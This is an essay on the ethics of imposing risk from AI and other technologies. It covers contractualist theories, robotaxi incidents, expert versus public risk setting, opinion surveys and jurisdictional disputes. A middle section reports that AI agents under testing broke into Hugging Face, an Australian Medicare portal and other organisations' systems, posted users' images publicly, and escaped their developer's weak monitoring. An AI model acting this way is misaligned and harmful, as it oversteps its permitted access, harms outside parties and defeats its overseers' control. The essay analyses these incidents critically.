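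Hansson's test is difficult to apply because it requires deciding how much to include in the system. A developer could argue that AI will eventually produce medicines for everybody, so even people who never use it benefit from the whole enterprise. That argument could excuse almost any release. The test is useful only if the developer has to show that the benefits will reach the people at risk, not just that they will exist.

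*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a more practical tool. An analyst identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. For example, a company that tests its own AI agents benefits and decides, while the owner of a website that an agent attacks may be exposed without benefiting or deciding.

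### What people would have agreed to

Nobody can get consent from everyone a model might harm, so some philosophers ask what people would have agreed to. Charles Fried, whose argument Nozick discusses, suggested that people would accept a pool of normal risks, in which each person gains the right to impose such risks on others and grants them the same right. Nozick thought the pool somewhat unfair, because a child who dies from a risk someone else imposed never had the chance to use her own right.

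Frontier AI fits the bargain much less well, because a handful of companies can expose billions of people to risk, while a farmer who never uses AI imposes no comparable risk on those companies. Hypothetical consent is also only a guess about what people would accept. If developers make that guess, they have the same reason to favour themselves as when they estimate the chance of failure.

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge a rule by whether it can be justified to each person separately, so many small gains can't simply add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. But they disagree about when to make the comparison. On the ex ante view, defined in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, each person's claim depends on what they can expect before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Those who hold the ex post view compare what actually happens to each person.

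Suppose the AI service's one victim will instead be a randomly chosen customer. Each of the 10 million customers then saves $20 and takes on a one-in-10-million risk of death. If a death is valued at $10 million, that risk is valued at $1. On the ex ante view, every customer has good reason to accept. On the ex post view, one person will die so that others can each save $20, and no individual's $20 saving is as serious as that person's death.

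The ex post view seems to bring back paralysis, since driving and building also kill some people for the convenience of others. Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the view as still viable but accepts that it must answer this objection. On the ex ante view, the problem is that the service would become unacceptable if the company learned which customer would die, even though the number of deaths would be the same. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects to giving this information so much weight and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

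Under the ex ante view, the victim also has little to complain about afterwards, because the gamble was a good one for her when the company took it. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the view therefore can't explain why society should compensate her. Since banning every useful but dangerous activity would mean giving up far too much, Endörfer sees compensation as an important part of the compromise that makes such activities permissible. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, defends how the ex ante view treats many cases, but accepts that it may not be a complete ethics of risk.

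### Eight thousand deaths, scattered or all at once

Suppose an AI system exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, but two very different situations could produce that figure.

In the scattered case, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. The standard deviation is about 89 deaths, so the total will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. In the all-or-nothing case, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, and otherwise nobody does. The table compares the two cases, again valuing each death at $10 million.

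| Approach | Scattered deaths | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive now | An expected loss of $80 billion | The same |
| A probability limit on rights | One in a million for each person | The same |
| Compensation for those harmed | About $80 billion to victims' families | Impossible, because nobody survives to pay or be paid |
| Compensation for everyone exposed | $10 each | The same |
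| Hansson's fair system | Depends on what each exposed person gains | The same |
| Ex ante contractualism | Weighs each person's small risk against what they gain | The same |
| Ex post contractualism | About 8,000 people will almost certainly have a very strong objection | Almost certainly nobody will have one |
| Hypothetical consent | Depends on what people care about | Worse for anyone who cares about what outlives them |

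Nozick's second and third options differ here. He thought that if money can't compensate a dead person, the next best arrangement might be to pay everyone who faces the risk. He also noticed that people could, while alive, sell the right to a payment due on their death. A firm that bought these rights in the scattered case would collect on about 8,000 of them. In the all-or-nothing case, the rights would be worthless because the firm could never collect.

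If ex post contractualists discount each objection by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it, they get the strange result that the all-or-nothing system is much easier to justify, even though it could end humanity. Suikkanen's version narrows the gap, because all 8 billion people live under the same risk in both cases.

Many people would consider the all-or-nothing case worse, but they need a reason other than the total risk to people now alive. The most obvious is that extinction also prevents future lives. If 80 billion more people would otherwise have been born, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of another 80,000 lives. Cost-benefit analysts who count those lives will treat the all-or-nothing case as about 11 times as bad as if they counted only its 8,000 expected deaths. Whether to count them is controversial, since people who never exist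 can't be victims in the usual sense. Someone who gives no weight to unborn people could still object to losing everything humanity has built.

Small risks also accumulate. After 1,000 releases as risky as this one, each person would have faced roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of death. In the scattered version, the expected number of deaths would be about 8 million. Nozick recognised that many acts, each with a risk too small to frighten anyone, could together be intolerable, and that a central authority would be needed to choose which ones to permit. A limit on the risk of each release therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total.

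### San Francisco's robotaxis

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport officials had objected, and so had its fire department, which had recorded more than 50 cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. But the decision belonged to the state, so the people who would share the streets with the cars could not stop it through their city government.

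A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. It reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

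Waymo kept going, with a much better record. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers too few miles to establish the rate of deaths, since American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving.

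If the injury figures are right, Waymo can offer pedestrians an unusually good justification, because even people who never ride in its cars are less likely to be hit. Cost-benefit analysis and ex ante contractualism would then favour the service, as would Hansson's test, as long as the safety gain reaches everyone exposed. Someone might still reasonably disagree if a stalled car delayed the fire engine they needed.

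The good results don't fully justify the August 2023 vote. Waymo had driven only a small fraction of those miles by then, and the same decision covered Cruise. On the ex ante view, whether the approval was justified depends on what the commissioners could reasonably have expected at the time. Either way, the injured woman deserved compensation, even if robotaxis make the average pedestrian safer. Endörfer thinks the ex ante view can't explain why.

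Robotaxis that share software can also fail at the same time, as copies of one AI model can, so a failure can affect many people at once. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and the company suspended its service.

### Harm before any release

A regulator had approved the Cruise car to drive on the street, but the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 were still in training or under test, so there was no release to approve. OpenAI traced the worst incident, at Hugging Face, mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

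Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact anyone affected. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source. It worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done to Hugging Face and others. The incident also involved four accounts on four online services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

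The Australian government waited much longer for notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in parliament, dates the intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

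The public found out two weeks after the email, on 24 September. The government caused some of this delay. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness and switch off the portal, and its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An organisation that has suffered a break-in may also want to keep it secret, even when the people who rely on the organisation would want to know.

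In this case those people seem to have lost little. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and that ministers called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and technical information. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, and later announced plans for new legislation.

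By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations. They included the US departments of Commerce and Education, according to newspaper reports cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI generally doesn't name the organisations but lets them identify themselves. It also found 53 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to hosting sites at unlisted addresses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had got most of the images removed and was working on the rest. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations.

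The remedies OpenAI has described are notice, technical help and cleanup. It has not publicly announced compensation for any of these organisations, although a private settlement is possible. The civil penalties California is seeking from OpenAI would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. Under Nozick's second option, OpenAI would owe its victims at least the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, even where no private data leaked.

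Compensation would not make every such test acceptable. Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. A website's owner can restore an altered page, and a host can delete an image, but nobody can retrieve copies that strangers have already saved. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems could do damage that no payment would reverse.

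The best defence of these tests is that they protect outsiders too, by revealing dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public. Banning all tests that carried any outside risk would be another kind of paralysis. But OpenAI could have got most of this benefit while exposing fewer people. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted the early warning signs could have prompted a faster response. Better monitoring and isolation would have required some time and computing power from OpenAI and nothing from Hugging Face. An avoidable risk of this kind is hard to defend under any of the theories, because the people exposed gain nothing from the developer's failure to avoid it.

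People can't claim compensation for a harm they don't know about, so they need prompt notice even when the damage looks small. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment, according to SiliconANGLE. In September it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents. An analyst quoted in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) welcomed the framework but called it "internal and voluntary". OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days of their being "ready for disclosure", but OpenAI decides when they are ready.

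## Should experts or the public set the acceptable level of risk?

Somebody has to set the acceptable level of risk for people who have no chance to consent or refuse. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether experts or the public should decide, mostly in debates over nuclear power and pollution. People often fear a technology far more than its death toll seems to justify. Those who favour experts tend to see this fear as a factual mistake, while those who favour the public see it as an objection to something the death toll doesn't measure.

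### The case for experts

Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm led American regulators to spend huge sums on tiny risks and neglect larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that had already been mostly cleaned up. Children could have eaten a little of the soil there on 70 days a year without significant harm. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of career civil servants, protected from political pressure, to compare risks across agencies and direct money where it would save the most lives.

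The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds psychological reasons. People think a danger is likely if they can easily recall an example, and they pay little attention to probability if the outcome is frightening enough. For example, many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths within a year.

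Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis as a corrective. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* explains how American agencies put a price on risk. If workers earn an average of $61 more a year for facing an extra 1-in-100,000 annual risk of death, 100,000 of them together receive an extra $6.1 million for one expected death. An agency would therefore pay $6.1 million to prevent one death. Experts do the calculation, but the figure comes from ordinary people's choices. The method assumes that the workers knew the risk and could have taken another job, so it is a poor guide to risks that people can't refuse.

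### Starr's attempt to infer the answer from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way to find out what risks the public accepts without asking people. He assumed that society had learned by trial and error to balance benefits and deaths acceptably. He therefore estimated the risks of various activities from accident records and their benefits from sums of money, such as miners' wages.

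Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. By that ratio, if users accepted a 1-in-10,000 risk from a product they had chosen, bystanders who benefited equally would accept only about 1 in 10 million. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

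Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary risks, the best fit was the 1.8th power of the benefit instead of the cube. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. Without it, the best fit was roughly the sixth power. If both new curves were right, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk could not be a constant 1,000, because it would shrink about 18-fold each time the benefit doubled (2⁶⁻¹·⁸ ≈ 18). The benefits were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating what the economy would lose without it, but another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that people probably tolerate more risk when they can control or avoid it, but considered any exact ratio speculative.

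They also pointed out that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was when they accepted it. Some people may have put up with a risk because they could not stop it. Starr's method would be even harder to apply to frontier AI, which has no long accident record and has never caused the kind of catastrophe its critics fear most.

### Fischhoff's survey and its repetition

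In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 people directly how acceptable they found the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and some members' husbands. Some participants scored the risk of death from each activity or technology, while others scored its benefit to society. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, such as how voluntary it was, how well science understood it and how much dread it caused.

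Participants thought the activity should be safer in 50 per cent of their judgements, which undermined Starr's assumption that society had accepted existing risks. After the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants would accept, acceptable risk tended to rise with benefit, as Starr had claimed, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 (1 would be a perfect correlation). The nine scales largely reduced to two dimensions: how much people dreaded a risk and how unfamiliar it was.

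Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the Oregon group had (a rank correlation of 0.83), which is evidence against the idea that public fears mostly follow the latest alarm. But they were much less demanding than people in 1978 and asked for more safety in only 26 per cent of judgements, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared.

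Some answers don't seem like considered opinions. Participants ranked handguns as the riskiest of the 30 items but wanted almost no reduction in that risk, while those who had scored risks first thought skiing should be 12 times safer. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), participants' agreement was 0.37 on how large the risks were and only 0.21 to 0.28 on how much each should change. An average can therefore suggest a shared public standard where there is little agreement. Both samples were small, and participants were told the task was "difficult, if not impossible".

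### Are the public's fears errors or values?

The best evidence for the democratic side comes from comparing lay people with experts. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports that when experts judge risk, their answers closely follow the number of deaths per year. Lay people give fairly similar estimates of deaths, but when asked about risk, they also consider whether many people could die at once and whether future generations are threatened. Someone who considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 separate deaths may know that the totals are equal.

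An accident can also matter because of what it reveals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately but transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat such accidents partly as signs of trouble to come. It is sensible to view the Hugging Face break-in this way, since it did limited known damage but revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

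Sunstein replies that a strong feeling isn't necessarily a value. Someone who fears nuclear power because they think it kills more people than coal has made a mistake, and regulators should correct it rather than act on it. One test is to give people the facts and see whether they change their minds. *Science, Values, & Risk* reports that efforts to inform the public about risk, which began in earnest in the mid-1980s, did little to end the major conflicts. That could be because people disagreed about values, or because they didn't trust whoever was informing them.

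Otway, who had criticised Starr's method, later criticised surveys too. In 1982 he and Kerry Thomas argued that disputes about risk were really about whether institutions had a right to decide and who would bear the hazards. If they were right, a developer could measure the public's dread accurately and still lack the authority to impose the risk.

### Can experts estimate the risk and the public accept it?

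One compromise is for experts to estimate the risk and the public to decide whether it is acceptable. Britain does something like this for industrial hazards. After a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published the levels of risk it considered tolerable. It set an upper limit of a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of death for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It treats risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and expects companies to reduce anything in between as far as is reasonably practicable. A citizen can dispute these numbers without being an engineer. A House of Commons committee wanted a similar division for AI, with ministers setting the limits and specialists supplying the evidence.

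Dividing the work between experts and the public is harder when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey in which roughly 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. Suppose the public will accept a 2 per cent chance, and five experts estimate it at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 20 per cent. The system could be released if the decision were based on the median estimate, 1 per cent, but not if it were based on the mean, 6.2 per cent. Whoever chooses between the median and the mean therefore decides whether to release the system, even though the choice looks like a technical detail.

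Whoever chooses the experts also influences the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps worried people are more likely to study them. Either way, a panel of safety specialists would probably give higher estimates of the risk than a general panel of machine learning researchers.

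The public or its representatives would therefore have to set both an acceptable level of risk and a rule for handling expert disagreement. For example, they could require the mean estimate, or nearly every expert's estimate, to be below that level. The compromise works better for harms that developers can count, such as deleted files, because experts' estimates should converge as data accumulate.

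For now, developers mostly do both jobs themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the developer had done so.

### What the public says about release and testing

Several large surveys have asked about government control of AI. YouGov ran one in Britain for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran another. Gallup surveyed Americans, and so did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2025). YouGov also carried out the largest survey, the first Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic (2026) published.

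| Survey | Sample | What it covered | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK residents, published March 2025 | The importance of official power to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product | 88% |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
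| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, published October 2025 | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over, November–December 2025 | Government involvement in developing and regulating AI | 71% |

*Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum discussion opened by plex (2025), reports that only 5 per cent of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported fast, unregulated development. Anthropic found that 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans supported government involvement. The results are consistent enough to show that most people in both countries want more than the developer's assurance.

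Survey answers favouring "proven" safety don't show how strict the public's standard for deployment would be. No test can prove a system safe, so a law that took "proven" literally would ban every release. Many respondents may only have meant that developers should test thoroughly. Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three best ways of making AI benefit humanity, 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety, while 47 per cent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth.

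Framing affects experts too. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. People chose surgery more often when the researchers described its results as chances of survival instead of death, and the wording swayed doctors about as much as patients. Framing is therefore a better reason to word questions several ways than to leave the decision to experts.

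None of these surveys asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for a stated benefit. A more useful question might ask whether people would accept a model that would bring important medicines a year sooner but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Researchers could vary the probability and tell half the respondents the expected number of deaths, which is 100 in this example.

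Anthropic also asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI. Fifteen per cent trusted AI companies, 20 per cent trusted the federal government and 43 per cent trusted independent experts. Given the choice, the public might hand much of the decision to experts. That would still differ from Breyer's proposal if voters could change the experts' instructions or take the power back.

Sponsors can influence surveys through what they ask and what they publish. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both want tighter rules, and Anthropic linked its findings to its own policy proposals. Anthropic's finding that AI companies were the least trusted institution is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic itself. Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that educates the public about AI and promotes safeguards. The first donation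 came after the survey's fieldwork, but later rounds may partly measure opinions that Anthropic has paid to influence.

### What changes when people deliberate

The Anthropic Public Record is an opinion survey, so it records what people think before anyone has given them evidence. A citizens' assembly or jury gives its members time and information. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that they resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Experts and campaigners with different views brief the members and answer their questions. The members then discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and agree or vote on recommendations.

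In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. The jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. A single survey question about "AI" would not have revealed this difference. British data protection officials drew on the juries' results in their guidance on explaining AI decisions.

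In 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy. It is hard to trace any rule to its advice, a common problem with assemblies that governments can ignore.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and finds statements popular in every group. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a set of written principles used in training, and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's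 own. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the project did change a commercial product, though only slightly. Anthropic's staff decided which statements to combine, how to word them as principles and whether to use them. Participants decided how a model should behave, but they did not decide how much risk would justify withholding it.

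The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI in their own words and vote on one another's answers. The dialogues include people whom national surveys leave out, but participants spend much less time learning than assembly members do. None of these exercises is publicly known to have stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model.

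Deliberation is partly a response to the objection that the public knows too little. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, found that people could name many different risks when researchers described particular uses, but that they could use AI tools competently without knowing about harms in how companies develop them. A jury could learn about those harms in a day. It could also learn what a monitor's failure rate means, as jurors in criminal trials learn about DNA evidence.

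However, an informed jury knows more than the public it represents. If it approved a risky release, most citizens would have heard none of the evidence and might still object. The organisers' choice of speakers could also influence the verdict, so a developer should not run a jury on its own model. An independent body funded by a levy on developers could run it instead, and let both the companies and critics of AI check the briefing material beforehand.

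### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that would give scientists and the public a veto each. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described as hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*, the ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably.

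By the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, more than 50,000 people had signed, including religious leaders, politicians from the left and the right, and five Nobel laureates. Because signatories choose themselves, their number shows that the cause has broad backing but doesn't measure what most people think.

The two conditions roughly match the split between estimating a risk and accepting it. Superintelligence would need both scientists' judgment that it is safe and the public's consent, so neither group could overrule the other's objection. The ban would also cover training and testing, which a vote on release would not.

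But the statement doesn't define "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in. If 40 per cent of researchers see more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, broad consensus is far off, and a stubborn minority could prevent it indefinitely. Strong buy-in might mean 60 per cent support in a poll, or it might require a referendum. Switzerland held a referendum on genetically modified crops in 2005, and 55.7 per cent of voters backed a five-year ban on growing them. Parliament has extended the ban several times since. A supporter of the ban would call that caution, while Breyer might see it as public alarm turning into permanent policy.

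The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. If Americans approved a system, it could expose people to risk in countries that had refused it, as OpenAI's agents exposed Australia's health statistics portal. A global vote would be fairer in principle, but no institution could organise one, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely.

Future people can't take part in the decision, though an AI catastrophe could prevent them from existing and a long delay could deprive them of cures. Experts can include them in a calculation but have no special authority to speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060. These residents were more willing than others to favour costly projects with long-term benefits. A citizens' jury on AI could copy this method, although its members could only guess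 what people in 2060 would want.

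## What happens when jurisdictions disagree about the same system?

A vote or a citizens' jury can decide only for its own country, but developers often release a frontier model in dozens of countries at once. A government may refuse a system that is legal where its developer is based, as Italy did with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The developer's home government may withhold a system that other countries want, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5. A national government may try to overrule its own states, and a developer may publish an open-weight model that reaches countries whose governments never approved it. The side that can cut off the developer's customers or servers usually prevails, regardless of whose view of the risk is sounder.

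### Italy's bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against both systems over privacy, not alignment. In March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, saying it had met the Garante's conditions. OpenAI also gave more information to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it, according to ANSA (2023), so the Italian regulator's action changed what OpenAI told users in countries that had not demanded it.

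The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, which probably explains some of the recovery.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not reporting the breach and for failing to show a legal basis for training on personal data. In February that year, Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. Under EU privacy law, a company with a single European base answers mainly to the regulator there. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the fine in March because the Garante should have passed its unfinished case to Ireland. The judgment was based on jurisdiction,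 not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. A company can therefore change its regulator during an investigation by opening an office. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises them directly.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was harder to regulate. When the Garante asked in January 2025 how its chatbot handled Italians' data, the company replied that it had never entered the Italian market and EU privacy law did not apply. It had also removed its app from Italian app stores. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in, so it banned the company from processing the data of anyone in the country, with immediate effect. According to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, DeepSeek complied only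 in part, since people who had already installed the app could still use it.

More than ten months later, officials at Italy's competition authority asked the chatbot in Italian how it was, and quoted its friendly reply in a decision about DeepSeek's warnings to users. The decision (AGCM, 2025) accepted DeepSeek's promise to warn users in Italian that answers may be inaccurate, and to show Italian terms of service whenever it detected an Italian internet address. The authority had negotiated how DeepSeek should serve Italians even though another Italian authority had forbidden the company to process their data. DeepSeek could presumably use the same location check to block Italian users.

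OpenAI sold subscriptions and was building a European business, so it had a lot to lose from a ban. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free and had no office outside China. It may have negotiated with the competition authority because the risk was small and the promises required little of it. According to PPC Land (2026), the authority can fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it breaks them and suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets.

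### Allies cut off from Fable and Mythos

For 18 days in June 2026, American export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign users, including allied governments. Many of those allies had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical software. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security.

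A week before the order, the Trump administration had issued a memorandum on AI and national security, telling the national security agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system American forces depended on. As Just Security pointed out, the government then made Anthropic switch off a system that America's allies depended on.

Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. Washington was reportedly unwilling to restore British access, and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to one (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*). There is no public evidence that either request changed the outcome. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* had predicted that access would return, partly because the controls also shut out foreign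 staff at American developers. If that was an important reason, the allies regained access to Fable because the controls were hurting the United States.

The allies did not regain full access as soon as the controls ended. Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The EU had also waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for an earlier Mythos model.

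An ally has few ways to retaliate against a home government that withholds a model. The ally can build its own, but this is expensive, and Britain and Europe still depend heavily on American companies. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Chandler that about 90 per cent of the British government's cloud spending goes to large American providers. Civo competes with those providers, so Boost has a commercial interest in the complaint.

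A country can also bargain with something developers need, such as data centres. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended that government agencies get early access to frontier models trained in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Early access would give Australia some influence in return for hosting data centres, but the United States could still impose export controls on an American company that used them. The committee also wants Australia to support adapting open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off.

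### Washington against the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress had already shown little support for a broad ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.

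The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which would have required developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit that xAI had brought against the law. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one the following month, before a court ruled on whether the original was constitutional. State politicians were already trying to revise the law before the order, so federal pressure may only have sped up the change.

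Colorado's law was not mainly about frontier models. The laws that do focus on them, in California, New York and Illinois, have survived so far. A developer can largely comply with the California and New York laws using one safety framework, which weakens the complaint that every state imposes different rules.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, which Congress has not passed. The same month, OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main requirements of the state frontier laws into a federal law, then stop states from regulating the same risks.

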